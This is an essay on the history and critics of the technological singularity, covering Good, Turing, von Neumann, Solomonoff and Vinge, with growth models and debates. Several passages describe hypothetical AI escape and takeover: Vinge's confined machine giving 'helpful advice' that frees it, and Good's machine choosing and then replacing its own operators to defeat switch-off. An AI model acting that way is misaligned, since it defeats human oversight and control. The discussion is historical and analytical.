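# The Technological Singularity: Its History, Its Critics and Its Believers

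## What does "the singularity" mean?

The technological singularity is a predicted break in history, after which human affairs would take a course that people today cannot foresee. Those who predict it expect accelerating technology to cause the break, and most of them have in mind machines more intelligent than people, which would design machines more intelligent still. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of such a break in the 1950s. The statistician I. J. Good described the runaway growth of machine intelligence in 1965, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the name from 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a mass readership in 2005. These men did not all mean the same thing, and evidence that bears on one meaning often doesn't bear on another.

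### From mathematics to history

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a finite value. The simplest case is y = 1/x. When x is 0.01, y is 100; when x is a millionth, y is a million; when x is zero, y has no value, because division by zero is undefined. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, uses this function to explain the word's origin. Astrophysicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole, where a collapsed star reaches apparently zero volume and infinite density. The centre is surrounded by a surface called the event horizon. No light escapes from inside it, so nobody outside can see what happens there.

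Writers have applied both images to history. In 1958 Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge's 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, the earliest use in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, instead compares the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the impenetrable space-time at a black hole's centre. In a 2001 account included in the same entry, Vinge said that von Neumann expected technical progress to go so far that the situation became unknowable, while he himself expected this to happen because technology had made something smarter than people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected that without superhuman minds there would be only a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb.

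The image of infinity is about growth, while the image of a horizon is about what observers can know, and a horizon could exist even if every quantity stayed finite. Few writers argue that any quantity will become infinite. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defines a singularity strictly, as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, but he expects the laws of physics to prevent one. He adds that today's computers are so far below the physical limits that a climb to those limits would reasonably approximate a singularity. Kurzweil also expects growth rates to stay finite, and holds that they will merely look like a rupture to people who have not enhanced their brains.

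### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects an intelligence explosion, sorted the confused uses of "the singularity" into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). He gave each school a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

The core claim of the accelerating change school is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict the dates of future inventions. Kurzweil is the school's best-known advocate, and his book puts the singularity at about 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, that date appears to rest largely on extrapolating trends in computer hardware and a guess at how much machine computation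 it would take to disrupt society.

Vinge's school, the event horizon, holds that human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, and that the future will differ in kind once something smarter takes over. The strong version is that nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as intelligent, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable.

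Good's school is the intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so if technology can raise intelligence, each can keep improving the other. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence surges to superhuman levels before physical limits stop it. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) treats the intelligence explosion as the core sense of "singularity" and separates it from a "speed explosion", in which machines only get faster. If computers double in speed for every two years of work, and computers do the work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the endless series of doublings is complete within four years. Speed alone may achieve little. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, sped up and given a thousand years of doggy living,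 would ever arrive at a human insight.

Yudkowsky argues that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. A forecast of 2099 that extends today's hardware curve past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts Vinge, because it predicts what superhuman minds will do. It also contradicts Good's school, because machines designing hardware would work at the speed of transistors and outpace the old curve. Kurzweil answers that machines improving their own designs are what will keep his curve going after people can no longer keep up.

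Kurzweil's disagreement with Vinge is harder to settle. Kurzweil finds it difficult, "although not impossible", to see beyond the singularity, and he describes what he expects in some detail. He predicts a civilisation that remains human, with superhuman intelligences that will seem to ordinary people like devoted servants. Vinge wrote that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Even so, the two men disagree less about dates than the division into schools suggests. Vinge too extrapolated from hardware, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the approach to the singularity could be forecast, and was pessimistic only about what came after it.

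Sandberg (2009) counted nine senses of the term in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Some only subdivide Yudkowsky's three schools, separating the arrival of superintelligence from the intelligence explosion that might produce it. Another sense is a phase transition, a shift to a new form of organisation, in which case the beginnings of farming and of industry may also have been singularities. The term can also mean a crisis caused by growing complexity and interconnection. Or it can mean the inflection point of an S-shaped curve, where progress is fastest and starts to slow down, which is close to the opposite of what Kurzweil means. One analyst fitted such a curve to the history of physics and put its midpoint in 1925, so the singularity in physics would be long past.

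Sandberg also describes a version that needs no acceleration. If human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low level, people may notice little for a long time and then see machines quickly cross the narrow range of human intelligence. His survey also suggests that historical data on growth can support or undermine claims of accelerating change, but can probably do neither for the intelligence explosion or the prediction horizon.

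### How growth can reach infinity

Several of these senses turn on how fast something grows when it feeds on itself. Let A stand for the level of a technology, or of knowledge, or of machine capability, and let its growth depend on its own size:

dA/dt = cA^p

The left side is the amount that A gains per year. The constant c scales that gain, and the exponent p measures how strongly it depends on the current level of A. Dividing by A gives the percentage rate of growth, cA^(p−1). If p is below 1, that rate falls as A grows. If p is 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate rises as A grows, so growth is hyperbolic and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

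If A = 1 at the start and c = 0.1 a year, growth begins at 10 percent a year in every case. After t years, the solution is A = (1 + 0.05t)² for p = 0.5, A = e^(0.1t) for p = 1, and A = 1/(1 − 0.05t)² for p = 1.5.

| Years elapsed | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

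After ten years the three cases are still within a factor of two of each other. In the last column the first doubling takes almost six years, and each later one takes about 71 percent as long as the one before it, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. An exponential curve never reaches infinity in a finite time, however steep it looks. The date of the infinity is very sensitive to the exponent. With the same c, p = 1.1 puts it a hundred years away instead of twenty.

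Some growth curves fall between the exponential and the hyperbolic. Sandberg reports calculations by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which the growth rate of A exceeds A by only a logarithmic factor. If dA/dt = (1 + log A)A, A grows as a double exponential, so its percentage growth rate keeps rising but A stays finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, A reaches infinity at a finite time. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil said he found it hard to justify an exponent greater than 1 on theoretical grounds, and he tentatively settled for the double exponential.

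Some economists go further and reject any model with p above 1, because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks they reject these models too quickly. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, and they show only where the theory stops applying. A hyperbolic formula may describe growth well for a long time and then fail. World population is the standard example. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a hyperbolic curve (p = 2 in the equation above) that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population stopped following the curve after about 1970, and the predicted date has now passed. The date when such a model reaches infinity is best read as a deadline by which something the formula leaves out must have changed the pattern of growth.

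### AGI, superintelligence and self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. Authors set the thresholds differently. Chalmers distinguishes three levels: AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and superintelligence, which would exceed that person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. Hutter already calls the second level super-intelligence. Nick Bostrom's definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious, but excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do much that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the latter.

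Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems do the same, with less and less human work. The phrase is now used loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds "self-improvement" applied to programs that revise their own answers, models that train on data they generated, agents that rewrite their own code and systems that carry out AI research. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a process is recursive when the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. Revising an answer is not enough, because it does not make the program better at revising. The cycle can involve people, AI agents and automated tests together, and does not require one machine to rewrite itself.

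*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that fully automating AI research does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without any growth in human labour or computing power. Research may get harder as it advances. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore puts the threshold for acceleration at the point where a gain in research ability raises productivity enough to outweigh the added difficulty, whatever the system's level of intelligence at that point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that weak self-improvement loops, which still involve people, are arguably running already; fully autonomous loops might lead to hyperbolic growth, or might fizzle out because evaluation methods cannot keep pace.

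### Four ways to understand a mind

Critics often accuse singularity believers of assuming they understand how to build a mind. "Understand" here can mean being able to produce a mind, explain how it works, predict what it will do, or control it.

Kurzweil's route to human-level AI depends on a detailed account of how each region of the brain works. His story, he writes, is "predicated on the idea that we have the ability to understand our own intelligence". Other routes require less understanding. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that a close enough simulation of its physical processes would behave intelligently. The people running the simulation might still not understand why it did. Vinge imagined the first superhuman machine surprising its makers while they were "just tweaking some parameters". Slow progress in brain science is strong evidence against an early singularity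 if building such machines requires understanding intelligence, but weak evidence if it doesn't.

Being able to explain how a system works does not mean being able to predict what it will do. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, wrote the rules by which it searched and scored positions. Yet they could not have predicted its next move without running the program or playing as well as it did. Yudkowsky uses this example to state the strong form of Vinge's claim. But the example also counts against that claim, because anyone who knew that Deep Blue was playing to win could have predicted that it would beat a beginner. Even that kind of forecast is impossible for a mind whose aims are unknown.

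Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge quotes this condition, but Kurzweil, Chalmers and Sandberg all end the quotation just before it. Vinge doubted that locking the machine up would keep it under control. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do, and to consider how long they would need to come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

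## Where did the idea come from between 1950 and 1985?

Most of the texts that later believers cite as founding documents were written between 1950 and 1985. They record the ideas of Alan Turing, John von Neumann, I. J. Good and Ray Solomonoff, though von Neumann's remark reached print only through an obituary a friend wrote about him. The four men differed over how much a builder would need to know about minds, and none claimed to have a design ready.

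### Before the computer

Some histories start much earlier, with the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet. In a sketch of human progress published in 1795, he argued that better science improves education, that better education speeds up science, and that the process has no fixed limit. Because he described this feedback loop, he can fairly be called a forerunner of the accelerating change school. But his loop depends entirely on people, and he expected steady improvement with no sudden break.

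The novelist Samuel Butler has a stronger claim. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about dangerous machines, quotes his 1863 article "Darwin among the Machines". Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors by making their machines more powerful and self-regulating every day, and he wanted every machine destroyed. He described machines displacing humanity, but in the quoted passage people still make the improvements. His account also doesn't require anyone to understand a mind, because useful additions accumulate as they do in animal breeding.

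John W. Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution" comes closest to an intelligence explosion, since its thinking machines design a successor better than themselves. But a story gives no reason to believe that this would happen, or that it would happen at a particular speed. Good (1965) turned the idea into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He knew that fiction had the idea first, and in the paper he found it curious that people outside science fiction made the point so seldom.

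### Turing's schoolmaster

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) asked what would follow if thinking machines were possible. He thought that once machine thinking had started, it would not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and he referred his listeners to Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

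In his talk, Turing described machines surpassing humans through learning and conversation. He did not say that they would design better machines, so he anticipated the outcome of Good's argument but not its mechanism.

At the very start of the field, Turing separated producing a mind from explaining one. He suggested that the machine be educated by a schoolmaster who was forbidden any detailed knowledge of its inner workings. A mechanic could return the machine to an earlier state if something went wrong, but could take no part in the teaching. A year before, in his paper on the imitation game, Turing (1950) had explicitly allowed for engineers building a working machine whose operation they could not satisfactorily describe, because their method was largely experimental. He thought programming an adult mind by hand would be too slow, estimating that it would take sixty people fifty years.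 He preferred to program something like a child's mind and then educate it, though somebody still had to find the right child program.

### What Ulam wrote about von Neumann

*John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a long obituary by Ulam (1958), includes a four-line remark about an essential singularity. The remark concerns the ever-accelerating progress of technology and changes in "the mode of human life". Ulam wrote that beyond the singularity, human affairs "as we know them, could not continue".

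The words are Ulam's. In the sentence before, he quotes von Neumann directly on the possibility that humanity would lose interest in science. The singularity sentence has no quotation marks, and Ulam doesn't date the conversation or say which of the two men came up with the image. The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that Ulam sent a draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, explaining that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline. The draft already contains the sentence exactly as it later appeared, and Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word.

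The sentence also does not mention computers, brains or intelligence, and Vinge acknowledged that his own idea differed in this respect. It says only that the present way of life could not continue. The stronger claim, that nobody can know what would come afterwards, was added later.

On the next page Ulam assesses von Neumann as a forecaster. He writes that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were "amazingly correct", but that after the war he wrongly thought an almost immediate calamity was extremely likely. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too rational a view of the causes of historical events, perhaps because of an over-formalised use of game theory. He also says that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function beyond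 the region where it was first defined, and a singularity is a point where the extension breaks down. Ulam doesn't connect this passage to the earlier one about the singularity, but they may be connected, in which case the image of a singularity was about the limits of extrapolation.

Von Neumann did discuss machines that build machines, in lectures that lukeprog quotes. In 1949 he argued that automata, or self-operating machines, have a critical size. Below it, a machine can only produce machines simpler than itself. Above it, production can become "explosive", with each machine making others that are more complex and have higher potential. This is a better precedent for the intelligence explosion than the obituary, although it concerns complexity and leaves open whether complex machines would be intelligent. Von Neumann never completed the theory, and Ulam says that his illness and early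 death allowed him only a beginning.

In his 1950 paper, Turing asked whether a machine could be like an atomic pile above the critical size for a chain reaction, so that one idea put into it would set off many more. The comparison was a natural one in those years, and Good later adopted it.

### Good's lizard

Good had worked under Turing as a codebreaker during the war, and he came to the subject gradually. In a review of a book on calculating machines, Good (1951) suggested that a machine would probably go from intellectual inferior to intellectual superior once it could program itself. He thought even computers designed before 1948 might think for themselves, given a suitable program and a source of random numbers.

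By the end of the decade Good had most of the argument. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is a lecture he gave at IBM about the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's network of artificial neurons. Rosenblatt wanted a machine that would form concepts, such as "square" and "circle", without precise programming and without its makers first understanding those concepts. Good was sceptical of the results so far, because Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems and nobody had properly reported the experiments. But he liked the approach. He wrote that it may be possible to copy the brain's structure without understanding it, so the impression that nobody could imitate intelligence without accurately understanding it is "not logically watertight". This point bears directly on the later dispute about understanding. He added that random connections might solve some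 design problems by evading them.

At the end of the lecture he supposed that a good enough machine would cost perhaps $100 million. People could then set it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow in which machines took over all scientific and technological problems. Whether the result was Utopia or human extermination would depend on the machines, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good also expected little warning. If an artificial brain were of no real use until it neared a critical size, the world would go very quickly from no good machines to a great many. He valued work on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen that transition and give people time to adapt.

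The 1962 version of the idea is the most concrete. The starting point for Good, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, is a comparison with evolution. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million passed in human form. Most of the difficulty must therefore lie in the earlier stages, and the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, Good proposed the following steps:

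1. At many times the expense of the lizard, build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby.
2. For a small percentage more, reach the level of the baby Newton, or better.
3. Educate the machine, by demonstration, reward and punishment at first and later by talking to it.
4. Teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which assumes that the difference between an ordinary person and a genius is tiny compared with the difference between a lizard and a person, and that builders would find the smaller gap easy to cross. Evolutionary time is weak evidence for this, because a change that evolution made quickly may still be hard for engineers. Good himself suggested that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, as a business can be too large, and that there might be a ceiling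 that left machines "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up. He thought a ceiling was unlikely, but if one existed, he put his hopes for an explosion of science in specially bred human geniuses.

Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He eventually wanted a single machine, controlled by the United Nations, and imagined that an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit would decide to join together.

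### The argument of 1965

Good's 1965 paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine," a sentence few later writers repeat. He gives this claim little direct support. He says such a machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve the problems "created by microbes and men" as well as those it created itself.

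The intelligence explosion takes up only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

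The third step mostly follows from the first two, except that the definition compares the machine with any single person, while teams design computers. The fourth does not follow, because each machine could design a better successor by a smaller margin than the last, and the improvement could continue forever without getting far. Good says nothing about how the difficulty of the next design compares with the ability of the last designer, and the later formal versions of his argument are largely attempts to address this omission. He does answer a different objection from the scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since people can make human brains more cheaply by having children. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for double the cost.

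To value the machine, Good used an economist's estimate that J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He proposed a value of a million Keyneses, "although the sign is uncertain", and said that humanity might become redundant. He also wondered whether a machine could feel pain, and whether people should dismantle an obsolete one.

The proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it reflects the same uncertainty. It relies on the machine to solve the problem of controlling it, and Good's paper doesn't explain how to make the machine docile. In a 1970 passage that lukeprog reproduces, Good argued that being ready to switch off the power would not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, have them well paid and later replace them with robots. He called for an association to study the question, and hoped for a thorough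 discussion of the safeguards by 1980. By the end of the century he suspected that "survival" in the paper's opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction", according to a third-person autobiographical note quoted in James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

### The subassembly theory

The passage on the explosion is a small part of the 1965 paper. Most of the rest is about memory, meaning and the brain, because Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine required understanding more about "the human brain or human thought or both". He contributed a theory of how one thought leads to the next.

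He took his basic unit, the cell assembly, from the psychologist Donald Hebb. It is a large group of neurons, spread across the cortex, that keep one another firing for about half a second. It may stand for a word or a familiar phrase. A firing assembly tends to suppress the rest of the cortex, so only one dominates at a time, and a ten-second sentence corresponds to about twenty assemblies in a row. Learning consists of changes in the strength of the connections between neurons.

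Good added that when an assembly tires and breaks up, smaller and more tightly connected groups within it stay active, typically for about ten seconds. He called these groups subassemblies. A person's next thought depends on sensory input, the assembly now firing and the subassemblies still active from recent thoughts. Two ideas are associated to the extent that they share subassemblies, which is why holding several good clues in mind together helps a person recall a name.

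Good's best illustration is the mathematician A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. If the brain has one assembly for each of the ten digits, the current digit alone can't determine the next, since a 6 is followed by different digits in different places. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the stretch he had memorised, the last six always determine the next digit. For example, 5 follows 415926. Each of those six digits has left subassemblies that have been fading for a different length of time. Together they form a pattern that occurs only once, and that pattern triggers the next digit.

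The theory also tries to explain abstraction. People can see that "ferry" goes with "fare", as "bus" does, even if they have never met "ferry" and "fare" together. Good supposed that assemblies which share many subassemblies form a clump, and that in time a new assembly forms to represent the clump, in this case "vehicle". He said that making sure this would happen was one of the most vital problems in designing the machine, and he did not claim to have solved it.

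He expected the machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, with very many parts working at once. The connections might be made by radio. Each artificial neuron would have a tiny transmitter and receiver, and the more exactly two neurons were tuned to each other, the stronger their connection would be. Successful use would sometimes strengthen a connection by one step, and disuse would sometimes weaken it. People would teach the machine by reward and punishment, much as they teach a child, and it would help if the machine had a body of some kind. An ordinary computer would handle the more formal work.

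Good thought a builder had to understand less than his opening suggests. Nobody would need to solve all the problems of meaning, because a network with the right settings would learn meanings from experience. He even thought that money could replace insight. A well-designed machine of a billion components might be taught to become ultraintelligent, and a much more careless design with ten thousand times as many components might do equally well. But nobody knew the right settings, and without better theory, finding them might take too many experiments to be practical. Some design was certainly necessary. Hebb's original theory had no inhibition, so a single assembly would have spread until it filled the cortex. Good therefore added a central control that damps activity when it rises too high.

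He called the whole theory speculative and said it still needed quantitative development and experimental tests. Yet he concluded that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. None was built by then, and nothing in the subassembly theory implied that date. His forecasts had also changed over time. In 1959 he had estimated twenty years for a really useful artificial brain, give or take a factor of one and a half, which put it between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he said 1978.

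### Solomonoff's arithmetic

Ray Solomonoff attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting at which AI got its name. He invented algorithmic probability, a mathematical theory of prediction, in 1960, according to Grace Solomonoff's biography *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026). In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he wrote equations for the intelligence explosion that Good had only asserted.

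He began with a list of milestones. The first was Dartmouth, and the second was a general theory of problem solving, which would cover learning and the invention of new concepts. Next came a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, then one that could read almost any English text and use what it read. The last three were a machine with roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and science, a machine equal to the whole community of computer scientists, and a machine many times as capable as that community.

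Of AI's founders, Solomonoff relied most heavily on a general theory of intelligence, and he saw it as the bottleneck. He estimated that it would take anything from one to fifty years, with two to twenty-five much more likely, and complained that the commercial success of expert systems (programs built from many facts about one field) was drawing graduate students away from theory. Other gaps in knowledge worried him less. He thought researchers could emulate the unconscious mind without knowing how it works, and that a machine should learn English because programming every nuance by hand would be too arduous. Two years later John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, was less willing to predict when a theory would arrive. In *The far out future of AI* (1987) he placed human-level AI between five and five hundred years away, since researchers had not even identified some of the major conceptual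 problems.

Solomonoff's equations describe what happens once the machines exist. Let n be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with n = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on new machines:

dn/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = kn

The first equation says that the community grows by whatever the yearly budget buys. The second says that the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of people and machines working on it. With a purely human community, computing power per dollar was doubling every four years, so k = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Double the community, and the doubling time falls to two years. Combining the equations gives

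dn/dt = R + k(n² − 1)/2

When n is large, the n² term dominates, so growth becomes hyperbolic for any positive R, with the same exponent of 2 as in von Foerster's population formula.

To find the starting point, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would cost $100 billion. If the cost halves every four years, it falls about a thousandfold in 40 years, to $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives R = 0.1, and the equation reaches infinity 11 years later, in about 2036. Solving it for the years between gives the following course.

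| Years after the start | Size of community (n) | Computing power per dollar (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 9.8 | 10 | 87 |
| 10.9 | 100 | about 8,700 |
| 11.0 | no finite value | no finite value |

The first doubling of the community takes almost half the time, and the rise from ten to a hundred takes about a year. The size of the budget matters surprisingly little. Raising it tenfold brings the infinity forward to about four and a half years, and cutting it tenfold delays the infinity to about twenty-one, because the human scientists keep making computing cheaper.

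Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that date, and he claimed only that the community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within the 11 years. He thought the weak point was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling steadily. Past falls had depended on a series of radically new technologies, and for those not yet discovered there was only "a faith based on performance of the past". In an afterthought, he allowed that hardware equivalent to a brain might cost three to ten times more than he had assumed. He thought another error would offset this: a smaller machine might match the community, because the parts of one large machine communicate far better than separate scientists do.

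Solomonoff makes two further assumptions that he discusses less in the essay. The first is that research never gets harder as it advances. If it does, the infinity may disappear. The second is that the software will be ready. The date of 2036 comes entirely from the price of hardware, and it holds only if somebody has found the general theory by then, which he had just said might take fifty years.

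He based his account of the social effects on the model's factor of a hundred. The previous century had brought relativity, cars, aircraft, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, and he asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. He worried about how people would use them, because even with decades to think about nuclear energy, he wrote, they had used it badly. His remedy was to have intelligent machines explain each new technology in terms that people could follow, and he thought people would be foolish to use one that the machines couldn't explain. The machines should also predict the results of social policies, although publishing a forecast can change what happens. If several forecasts would each come true if published, either the machine would need ethical guidelines for choosing among them or a person would have to choose. He did not discuss Good's worry that the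 machine might not be docile.

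## How did a speculation become a movement?

Vernor Vinge gave the idea its lasting name in 1982. It attracted a quarrelsome following in the 1990s and got its own institute in 2000.

### A novelist's problem

In a 2001 recollection that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces, Vinge said he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel. It had occurred to him that once machines matched people, the creative impetus would no longer come from people. He developed the idea in a 900-word column for *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling" at the subject.

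The column was partly about the difficulty of writing novels. Vinge thought the singularity already troubled a number of science-fiction writers because it ruled out any realistic story about an interstellar future. An author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough to keep the world intelligible. Ten years later Vinge described an "opaque wall across the future". Writers who tried to work out in detail what technology would do had once set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to an unknowable future soon. This is weak evidence about the future, since a writer may fail to imagine a world for reasons unrelated to it. But it explains why the idea spread first among people who read and wrote science fiction. By 1994 it was familiar enough among them for the magazine *Science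 Fiction Eye* to mock it as an illness whose sufferers found microelectronics boring and genetic engineering obsolete.

### The paper of 1993

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* in March 1993, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He listed four ways in which technology might produce superhuman intelligence:

1. Researchers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
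2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
3. The links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman.
4. Biologists improve the human brain.

Vinge was confident partly because there were several routes, and any one of them would be enough. But the routes are less independent than they look, because he said the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. He also based his dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware over the previous decades.

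People could only guess how far hardware still had to go. Vinge reported that at a workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. The majority expected parity in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If computers double in power every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in about 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap in about 66. The second minority's worst case puts parity near 2058, long after 2030, the latest date Vinge said would not surprise him. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, so thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had gone well past the brain.

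Vinge expected two signs that the singularity was approaching. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, until the old predictions of technological unemployment came true. Ideas would also spread faster. When he began writing, a radical idea took decades to reach the general culture. By 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months, though he admitted that the change might only reflect his own ageing imagination.

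More unusually for a forecaster, Vinge described what people would see if he was wrong. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued against thinking machines. If they were right, or if neurons were as powerful as the second minority supposed, Vinge expected hardware improvement to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. People would have very powerful computers, but none would ever develop a mind. The period would look like a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress. This is a loose test, because hardware could level off for purely physical reasons, or keep improving for decades without producing a mind. Vinge continued to consider the possibility that he was wrong, and in 2007 he gave a whole talk on what would happen if the singularity never came.

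Vinge thought that if a singularity was possible, nobody could stop it. Advances in automation bring economic, military and even artistic advantages, so a law against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He applied the same reasoning to safety rules built into a machine, because rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it less capable than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the dangerous version.

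This argument fits awkwardly with the rest of the paper. Vinge also held that nobody could confine a superhuman machine or use it as a tool. If so, the country that won the race would gain nothing lasting. Competition would still drive people forward if they doubted this, or if each step before the last brought an advantage. But then the singularity is inevitable only as long as the competitors misjudge it or can't agree to stop, and Vinge gave no reason why that could never change. He did allow people some influence, comparing them to someone who starts an avalanche and can choose where to give the first push.

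Vinge thought the event might surprise even the researchers who caused it, which is possible only if they can build such a machine without fully understanding it. Yet he also believed that artificial intelligence would require people to work out first "what we really are". Partly for this reason, he thought enhancing people would probably be much easier, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. He called this approach intelligence amplification, and proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and brain implants for stroke patients. He had hoped it would also be safer, but concluded that he could not promise this. One reader of his draft pointed out that it would create a sinister elite, and Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one descended from animals that fought to survive.

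### The Extropians

The Extropians, a circle of transhumanists around the philosopher Max More, took up the idea of a singularity most eagerly. They favoured life extension, free markets and space travel, and they argued with one another on an email list. In 1991 one of them, Mark Potts, coined "singularitarian" for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. The word later came to mean someone who works to bring one about.

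In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, a regular on the list, collected comments on Vinge's paper, and many of the contributors rejected important parts of it. Max More expected a surge of progress but no break, because even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slow human institutions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to making unpredictability part of the definition. Vinge had told *Wired* in 1995 that things beyond the singularity were "completely unknowable". Bostrom pointed out that if this were true, nobody would have any reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could tell which present actions would help.

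The argument continued on the email list that September, in posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Hal Finney took up the common comparison of humans with insects, arguing that a butterfly understands nothing about people but still avoids them, so people might be able to predict the few things about superhuman minds that mattered to them. Damien Sullivan argued that superintelligences already existed, since companies build Boeing 747s that no single person fully understands. In his view, the singularity was already under way and consisted of language, money, writing and law.

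Hanson asked why faster computers should mean faster progress. Progress had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years, though the human brain had not become any faster. Over the past century, computers had become vastly faster, but the rate of economic growth had not changed much. Finney replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's thinking power to make a difference.

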